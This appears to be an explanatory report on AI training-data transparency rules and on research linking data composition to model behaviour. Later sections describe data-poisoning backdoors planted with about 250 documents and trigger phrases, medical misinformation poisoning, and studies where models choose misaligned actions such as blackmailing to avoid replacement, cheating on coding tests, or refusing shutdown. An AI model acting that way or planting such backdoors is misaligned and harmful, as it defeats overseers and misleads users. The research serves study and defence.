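A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. With 6 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 180 billion. C4 has 156 billion tokens, so a provider could train on all of it without naming it. A public fine-tuning dataset of 1 billion tokens would be about 0.02% of the total. The threshold makes sense for finding the main sources, but it can leave out small fine-tuning datasets, which matter to a validator because developers use them to shape behavior. However, a company that modifies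 someone else's model reports only the data it added, and a fine-tuning dataset could easily be more than 3% of that.

The list of domains is potentially the most informative part. A provider that ran its own crawler must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and a small company must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. On the most natural reading, a provider that had crawled 20 million domains would rank them by size and list the first 2 million, which might well supply most of the text. The provider doesn't have to say how much text came from each domain, so a reader could not tell from the list that a patent site was the largest source, as it was in C4. Snapshots of Common Crawl count as public datasets, so a provider that gets its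 web text from them names Common Crawl and need not list any domains for that text.

The provider names any models on the market that generated its synthetic data and links to their summaries where possible. A reader can therefore sometimes find out what data those models were trained on, which was the information missing for the synthetic German text in Soofi S. If the provider used an unreleased model of its own, it describes that model's training data only if it knows what they were and rights holders need the information. The provider reports feedback from AI graders in reinforcement learning in this part of the form, and feedback from people under other sources. It does not have to explain which responses either kind of grader preferred or why.

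### How trade secrecy removes proportions and filters

The European Commission says that providers need not disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". It asks for specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a legal right, and wants the details of how providers curate data and train models to stay confidential. This is a sensible compromise for copyright, since a photographer can object to the use of her pictures without knowing what percentage of the training set they made up, but a validator needs to know the proportions.

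Suppose two developers each have 4 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion of code and half a trillion of books, all from the same public datasets. The first trains once on everything, so code makes up 18% of its training tokens. The second trains on the web text once but on the code and books four times, which raises code to 40%. The second model would probably write better programs. Yet the developers could file identical summaries, because providers measure size before training starts and do not report how often they repeat data.

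Readers learn almost as little about filters. Providers describe what they did to remove illegal content, but the Commission does not require them to describe data selection meant to make a model more capable. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset must also indicate its general approach to choosing that part. If C4's creators had to fill in the form, they could truthfully write that they removed offensive pages from Common Crawl, and a reader would not learn that their word list affected dialects unevenly.

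Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed that the summaries give exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the think tank credits the Commission with adopting Open Future's categories of sources but complains that broad ranges replaced the figures. Maynard, who compiles the published summaries into a dataset, argues that the limit on what any one summary can reveal is "set low by design" and that the summaries' value, if any, comes from comparing them.

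### Four summaries and a Microsoft document

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, graded the earliest summaries against 242 criteria, weighted by importance. One evaluator marked each criterion as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another checked the marks. In January 2026 the researchers found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a Microsoft document that resembled the form.

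The summary for the Swiss Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Its developers completed every field and marked those that did not apply, so a reviewer can tell "none" from "no answer". The form doesn't require proportions, but reviewers can look for them in Apertus's documented training data, so they have relatively little need of the summary.

Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It left out the questions about user data. A reviewer would learn almost nothing about Phi-4's sources from the document. However, Microsoft did not label it as its legally required summary and may not have meant it to be one.

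In an optional comment, the developers of Bielik, a Polish model, explained that their data focus on Polish and EU legal and administrative text and include Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Polish bank could use this to decide whether the model is worth testing. But Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and its developers had to report only the data they added. Mistral had published no summary, so the bank would have had no official account of the pretraining corpus.

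Bria AI's summary received an A for usefulness, with a score of 95%. The company said it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and the form asks very little about licensed data, so the summary could get a nearly perfect score with few details. Blankvoort and colleagues were measuring how well a provider completes the form, which is what a regulator needs to know, but a high grade is not evidence that a reader could anticipate the model's faults.

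### Compliance since enforcement began

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a missing or inadequate summary is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

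Many large developers waited for the deadline. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized major providers for releasing new models without meeting even the Commission's reduced standard. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the research group behind Blankvoort and colleagues' study had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and believed about 20 more were missing. The summaries' average grades were mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

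The lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly taking its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary lists no domains, so readers cannot use it to check whether reddit.com was a source. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used, so readers cannot look up those pages either.

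Other answers were too vague to test. Anthropic gave a date up to which it had collected "some data". Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter out illegal content, which a reviewer can't disprove because it doesn't say whether the method was used. In xAI's summary for Grok, the part on illegal content did not mention removing child sexual abuse material, the problem that led LAION to withdraw its dataset.

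It can also be unclear which model a summary describes. Google published a single document for whole families of models, despite significant differences in how it trained them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries within a family, and these often revealed important differences. OpenAI had a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab could not tell whether OpenAI was relying on a rule that lets closely related models share a summary. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes other models for which the lab could find no summary, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's video generator Veo 3.1.

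On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says that the Commission chose developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine if it still does not reply. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about safety incidents.

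A broader measure of disclosure shows similar results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), led by Stanford researchers, scored 13 AI companies on what they reveal about their models. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, especially how they acquired it and its properties. The index came out in December 2025, so it doesn't reflect the summaries that appeared around the August deadline. Despite IBM's high score, its Granite 4.1 Vision is on the lab's list of models without a summary.

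### Quality rules for high-risk systems

A provider can comply with Article 53 while training on poor data, as long as it describes the data. Article 10 of the Act sets standards for the data themselves. It applies to high-risk systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page says include credit scoring that could deny someone a loan. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases and gaps, and state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. This is much closer to the scorecard review described earlier, though Article 10 doesn't require a lender to publish any of it.

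These rules were supposed to apply to credit scoring from August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. A bank that bases a credit-scoring system on a general-purpose model can show that its own fine-tuning and test data represent its applicants, but it cannot show this for the vendor's pretraining corpus. It is unclear how far back into the model's training the duty extends.

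### California's AB 2013

California enacted a similar disclosure law, AB 2013, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of their training data in twelve categories. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) lists among them the types of data, how the developer acquired them, and the presence of copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. The summary must also cover cleaning, filtering and other changes to the data, most of which a provider can leave out of the EU form. Developers must also describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and a good description would be close to a stated assumption.

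The answers so far have been poor. OpenAI wrote that it trains on publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labelers. This could describe almost any large language model, so it can't help a buyer choose between them.

Orr doubts that more detail about contents would be enough, because a list of sources does not explain why the developer chose them. Orr also argues that developers assemble datasets through improvised decisions and later present those decisions as an orderly plan. If so, reviewers should be wary of treating the reasons in a summary as the assumptions that guided the work. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes lawmakers for modeling such rules on nutrition labels without paying enough attention to research on which disclosures are effective.

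Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to have the law struck down. It argues that California is forcing it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compelling it to speak, in violation of the First. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The company asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse that refusal on 18 November. The court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

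### How far the summary takes a bank

A bank that buys a model has less information to review than one that builds its own. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods as proprietary. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The guidance excludes generative AI, so regulators have not told banks to apply this passage to purchased language models, but it is a reasonable standard for reviewing them.

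The bank that wants to sort customers' complaints by cause could learn a few useful things from a properly completed EU summary. The date of the newest data would show that the model might lack information about a type of account launched since then. The description of languages might give the bank reason to run extra tests on complaints in Spanish. The section on user data would show whether the provider has trained on users' conversations, which matters if complaints contain account details, though the bank's contract is a better protection. If the bank took its test complaints from a public website, a full list of domains could show that the model may have been trained on the answers.

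The bank could not learn from the summary how much of the training text was about banking, or whether a filter had removed pages with swear words, as C4's did, leaving the model with few examples of how angry customers write. When a complaint is about both a stolen card and a late mortgage payment, the model's choice may depend on what its graders rewarded in training, which the provider doesn't have to disclose. The bank would have some idea of where to test the model but could not predict the results.

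A bank that builds the sorter for use in the EU can ask for more information. Article 53 separately requires most providers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that integrate the models into their own AI systems. The documentation should cover the type and origin of the training data and the methods of curation, which the public form largely omits. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for these companies. Even a bank that gets no further information can follow the rest of the vendor passage, which recommends outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. It can do both with the complaints it receives, without knowing what is in the vendor's corpus.

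## Pretraining experiments that change one part of the data

Researchers can test what a data source does to a model by training two models in the same way on data that differ in one respect. These experiments reveal effects that even a complete list of sources can't, and they provide the best evidence that training data composition predicts behavior.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

The web contains a great deal of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from novels to safety research. Because a language model learns to continue text, a model instructed to act as an AI assistant might imitate the AIs in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. All four learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents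 in a late stage of pretraining called midtraining. They differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

The first model got the web text unchanged. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove text about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated some of the remaining documents to fill the gap. The third and fourth models got the unchanged web text plus about 1% synthetic text (some 5.5 billion tokens), such as news articles, research papers and film plots. AI systems misbehave in the third model's synthetic text, while in the fourth model's they face the same temptations and behave well.

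The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. One action is misaligned, meaning that the AI would be pursuing its own ends against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

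| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations in the synthetic text | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Web text unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A reviewer who knew only how the four datasets differed could probably have predicted most of this ranking, but the sizes of the effects would have been much harder to predict. Adding 1% of good examples did far more than removing 9% of the data, and the bad examples made no difference in new situations.

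Commercial models also go through fine-tuning and preference training, together called post-training, which could erase such effects. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, some of them about safety. They then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model pretrained on unchanged web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the good examples.

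The model trained with the bad examples did better after post-training than the model trained on unchanged web text. A reviewer who had read the billions of tokens about scheming machines would almost certainly have predicted the opposite. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behavior more easily from a model that has already learned to represent it, but they did not establish this.

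The timing of the data also matters. In one variant, the researchers added only 500 million tokens of good examples, all at the very end of pretraining. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for the model that received eleven times as many of these tokens throughout pretraining. A reviewer who knew the proportions of the data but not its order would greatly underestimate the effect of the smaller amount.

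The experiment only tested choices between two written actions, which differs greatly from testing what a model does when it has tools and a task. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so the researchers did not repeat runs with different random starting values. Their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. The good examples also lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by two to four percentage points and did not protect the model against the side effects of fine-tuning on narrow datasets.

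### How far the effect generalizes

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test that includes reinforcement learning. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' text about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

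On the original two-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. The researchers then ran seven chat tests, including real conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception. On most of these, the good and bad examples led to similar scores, and both versions did at least as well as the one with no extra text. The good examples gave better results in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, but the bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

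In the last group of tests, the models carried out tasks, including coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average across these tests.

OpenAI suggests one possible explanation, that the topic of the documents mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. Either kind of text about AI misconduct may make the subject more prominent in the model, and later training can then build on that. OpenAI's results do not refute those of Tice and colleagues, whose main experiment used about sixteen times as much synthetic text. But Tice and colleagues got a large effect from 500 million tokens, so the amount is probably not the whole explanation. The added text seems to have less influence as the test becomes less like that text, and a bank that wants an AI agent to handle payments needs to know how it behaves in tasks very unlike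 a two-choice question.

### Removing dangerous biology

The link between data and behavior is stronger for specialized knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, asked whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can undo safety training by fine-tuning the model further. The researchers trained models of the same size as Tice and colleagues' on similar amounts of text. (Tice and colleagues reused the unfiltered one for their own comparison.)

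A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A program then selected every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all of these, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a second program in midtraining to check the selected documents and restore those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

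On a standard multiple-choice test of risky biology, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, while random guessing would get 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

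The researchers also found it hard to teach the filtered models the missing kind of biology, even with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of it. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. An attacker could train for longer but would need suitable text. The biology dataset and related tests used in this study belong to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make.

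The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore get back much of what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this problem. No defense the researchers tried withstood both further training and a passage with the answer.

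Filtering is also less reliable for changing how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other teams that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect technical facts are easier to remove because they are precise and come from few documents, while a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge.

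Newer results show that even this distinction is too simple. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact the model had learned, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names. If a name was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned it without the other. When they trained a second model on the remaining text, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

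The first model got about 660 of the facts right, and the second still got roughly 400 of those right, perhaps by guessing from related text. The second also got some right that the first had got wrong. For example, with sentences about Warsaw removed, it no longer mistook Warsaw for the capital of the Czech Republic. Finding no sentence in the corpus that connects two names is therefore weak evidence that a model can't connect them. O'Brien and colleagues may have had more success because they removed whole documents across an entire subject.

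### Predicting loss from the mixture

Developers have a more immediate reason to study composition, because they must choose the proportions of web text, code and other material in the training data. A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from these proportions. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A loss of 1.4, for instance, means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 25%.

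Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed this formula:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ·exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on text from source i, and rⱼ is the share of training text from source j. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change in the mixture can remove, and kᵢ sets the size of the rest. More text from source j lowers the loss on source i if tᵢⱼ is negative and raises it if tᵢⱼ is positive. Researchers estimate the constants by training small models on several mixtures and fitting the curve to the models' losses.

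Suppose a developer has only code and web text, and trains three small models with 25%, 50% and 75% code. The fitted formula is L = 1.0 + 1.6·exp(−2.77r) for the loss on code and L = 2.8 + 0.05·exp(2.77r) for the loss on web text, where r is the share of code. Both equations fit the three models' losses exactly, and the developer can use them to predict the losses for a fourth mixture.

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Average |
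|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, measured | 1.80 | 2.90 | 2.35 |
| 50%, measured | 1.40 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 62.5%, predicted | 1.28 | 3.08 | 2.18 |
| 75%, measured | 1.20 | 3.20 | 2.20 |

If the developer cares equally about both kinds of text, the best choice is 62.5% code, which none of the three models used. A real forecast must also account for the size of the final run. Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, extrapolated the results to longer training and a larger model, and fitted the mixing law to those estimates. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the predicted best mixture for 100 billion tokens. It matched the performance of a model trained on the usual mixture after 73% as many steps.

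The formula has done well in tests with few sources. Ye and colleagues fitted it to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and tested it on eight others. Its average error was 0.037 for code and less than 0.01 for books and web text. Guessing the middle of the observed range gave errors of 0.88 for code, 0.13 for books and 0.10 for web text. In *Aioli* (2024), the same form explained an average of 99.1% of the variation in loss across six data settings. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* uses a different formula and reports accurate forecasts for new mixtures and larger scales from a few small runs, for both language and image models.

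The choice of formula matters more when there are many sources. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) compared several formulas on 64 models, each with 1 billion parameters and a different random mixture of 17 sources. On mixtures not used to fit the formulas, the average error was 7.0% for Ye and colleagues' formula, 2.2% for the one from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, and 1.5% for Dai and Zheng's own. On a loss of 2.5, an error of 7% is about 0.17, much larger than the gap between the best mixtures in the example. Dai and Zheng assume that sources share basic skills but compete for the model's limited capacity to learn specialized ones, so in their formula the effect of adding code depends on the rest of the mixture.

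A forecast from a small pilot run can be badly wrong if the full run repeats text more often. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up 20% of the training data. A pilot run of 500 million tokens would use that text once, but a full run of 8 billion tokens would use it 16 times, and a model gains less and less from repeated text. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia articles and web text. The share of web text chosen from a single small pilot was wrong by 85 percentage points.

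They fixed most of the error by shrinking the Wikipedia source along with the pilot, so that the model saw each article as often as it would in the full run. The share the pilot recommended was then within 10 percentage points of the best one, and the pilot used about a sixteenth of the full run's tokens. Without this fix, Zhou and colleagues needed a second, longer pilot to get as close, which raised the total training for the pilots to 19% of the full run. A reviewer who wants to check a developer's forecast therefore needs to know how often each source repeats, but providers can leave this out of the EU summary.

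Mixing laws are the clearest case of a numerical prediction made from a record of data proportions, but they predict only average loss. Dai and Zheng note that it isn't obvious how to get from the loss on a source to performance on a particular task. The link between loss and conduct is even less direct. Two models with the same loss could treat an angry customer very differently, because the few words that make the difference barely affect an average over billions of tokens. For the same reason, a few hundred poisoned documents could plant a hidden behavior while barely changing the average loss.

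### Tracing an answer to its training examples

Data attribution approaches the problem from the other direction, starting from something a model has produced and estimating which training examples caused it. The most direct way would be to remove one document, train the model again and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions are a method for estimating the result without retraining. For a training text z and a model output q, the formula is:

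Influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how small changes to each parameter would affect the loss on z, and ∇L(q) shows the same for q. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning z also makes q more likely. H, the Hessian, describes how these gradients change as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for some changes to a model being much easier to make than others. A high score means the model would have been less likely to produce q without z.

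For a model with 52 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers also need a gradient for every training text they want to score, and computing gradients for a whole corpus is roughly as much work as training on it again. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) approximated the Hessian to apply the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, but could search only a fraction of the training text.

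Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate which training texts most affected an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential text they found was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, regrets that the crew can't stay. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about bishops in colonial America. The result for the largest model does not establish that the novel caused the refusal. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was usually spread over many texts, and they warned that influence functions are a poor match for what happens when someone retrains a neural network. The formula assumes that training has reached a stable minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach.

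Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of models to check the method. They found outputs that a model got right only if its training data included a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and then looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence on each output. For one pattern, as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of those sentences contained it. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, at most 35% of the sentences contained the fact. The high-scoring sentences often mentioned only one of the fact's two names, which may help a model guess, but a reviewer could not use them to find where the model learned the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, so larger models could give different results.

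Even when attribution finds relevant text, deleting that text may not help much. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to look for the sources of a small model's toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers then scored individual tokens and trained the model to avoid about 2% of them, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The original corpus was the same throughout, so a reviewer who looked only at lists of toxic documents would have missed the most useful information, the token scores.

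Attribution at scale is still a research tool. Matlin and colleagues want developers to use it to choose pretraining data, but say it must first beat simpler methods at the same total cost. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Different methods can also give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the one that supports their claim. A bank should therefore ask a vendor which other methods it tried and whether it confirmed the result by retraining.

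### What a reviewer can take from these experiments

Data composition can decide whether a model knows a specialized subject, largely sets the average loss on each kind of text, and can shift a broad disposition, at least on questions similar to the added text. But researchers learned all of this by training models and comparing them. Someone who only read the data would have expected the stories about misbehaving AI to do lasting harm, and the model to fail factual questions that it could still answer.

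A controlled experiment can test a claim about training data, much as a separate test can check an assumption in a loan model. For example, a developer can write down before training that removing certain documents will keep the model from learning a particular subject, and then test whether it does. A bank can't run this test on a vendor's model, but it can ask whether the vendor did.

The main obstacle is cost. At $2 per chip-hour, one of Tice and colleagues' training runs would cost about $40,000. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need roughly 270 times as much computing, or about $11 million for each change to the data. Developers therefore run most of these tests on small models and assume the results will hold for the large one. A reviewer should also ask to see the evidence for that assumption.

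## 250 documents: small shares of data with large effects

Data proportions can predict a model's average loss, but a tiny amount of text can cause a fault that barely affects that average. The best evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a training set to change a model's behavior.

### The same fault in models of four sizes

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter,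 and inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data.

Souly and colleagues planted the documents to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only after a certain trigger phrase. In this case, the fault was producing gibberish. They chose it because they could measure it without further training.

They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of the data from that of model size. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, producing 72 models. To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 4 means that each token is as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely ones. An increase of 50 is enough to make the text noticeably worse.

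The attack failed with 100 planted documents. It worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The shares in the table are based on the roughly 420,000 tokens in those 250 documents.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents | Planted tokens per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 35 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 10.5 |
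| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.6 |

The planted documents' share of the training data was about 22 times as large for the smallest model as for the largest, yet the smallest model developed the weakest fault. In Anthropic's charts, its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. Halving or doubling the amount of ordinary text made little difference. The fault appeared once a model had trained on roughly the same number of planted documents, regardless of how much other text it had trained on by then.

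Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different fault, in which a trigger phrase made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted documents the model had trained on. The model rarely switched languages after phrases that only resembled the trigger. In fine-tuning, increasing the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

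Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would also be enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, where they would make up about 0.000003% of the data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues in larger models or applies to more complex behavior, which earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

The study also left open whether such a fault would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since found that a more harmful fault can survive it and was more reliable in larger models. They tested models of up to 4 billion parameters.

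### Why ordinary text doesn't dilute the fault

A very simple language model shows why the size of the corpus can matter so little. Suppose a program predicts what follows a phrase by counting what followed it in the training text. If n planted documents contain the phrase with a strange continuation, and m ordinary documents contain it with a normal one, the program's estimate is:

P(strange continuation | phrase) = n/(n + m)

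The formula does not include the total number of documents. If 250 planted documents contain the phrase and no others do, the probability is 100%, whether the corpus has a million documents or a trillion. If the phrase also occurs in a million ordinary documents, the probability drops to 0.025%. Only other documents that contain the phrase can counteract the planted ones, and when the phrase is rare, there are almost none.

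A neural network needs more planted documents than this program does, since 100 were not enough. We can model this by adding k imaginary normal examples to the denominator. With k = 100 and no real normal examples, ten planted documents give a probability of 9% and 250 give 71%, regardless of the size of the corpus.

The analogy is limited because the language-switching fault slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, even though the count would have stayed the same. A network uses many of the same parameters for different tasks, so learning from other text can gradually disturb the fault. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of some poisoned data.

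### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

False medical claims should be harder to plant, because the web contains plenty of correct medical text to counter them. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They used the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, and chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, these topics appear more than 14 million times in the Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

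The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on selected topics with misinformation. The resulting models gave more harmful answers on those topics and on other medical subjects. The researchers then tried smaller amounts, and NYU Langone, the health system where they work, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm even when misinformation replaced only 0.001% of the training data.

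Secondhand accounts differ on the size of the effect at that level. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. A clinical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%. The two may describe different tests, but both report a measurable effect from a share of the data that almost any composition table would round to zero.

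The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so a model can learn a false claim without losing points if no question depends on it. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers directly. They wrote a program that looks for medical claims in an answer and compares them with a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. A hospital could use a check like this without knowing anything about the training data, though it would work only for claims that the database covers.

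The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that the attacker has to keep the share at 0.001%, whereas Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents mattered and the share did not. Both could be right. A larger corpus contains more correct pages about a disease, so the attacker may need more false ones, but it probably contains no more examples of a trigger phrase that nobody else uses. In both cases, the effect depends on how much of the text about that phrase or topic is bad, which a table of broad sources does not show.

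### Why size is a poor guide to importance

A composition table for the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, rounded to a hundredth of a percent, would be identical with or without the 250 planted documents. If the whole corpus were public text, the EU template's 3% threshold for naming a dataset would be 7.8 billion tokens, more than 18,000 times the size of the planted text.

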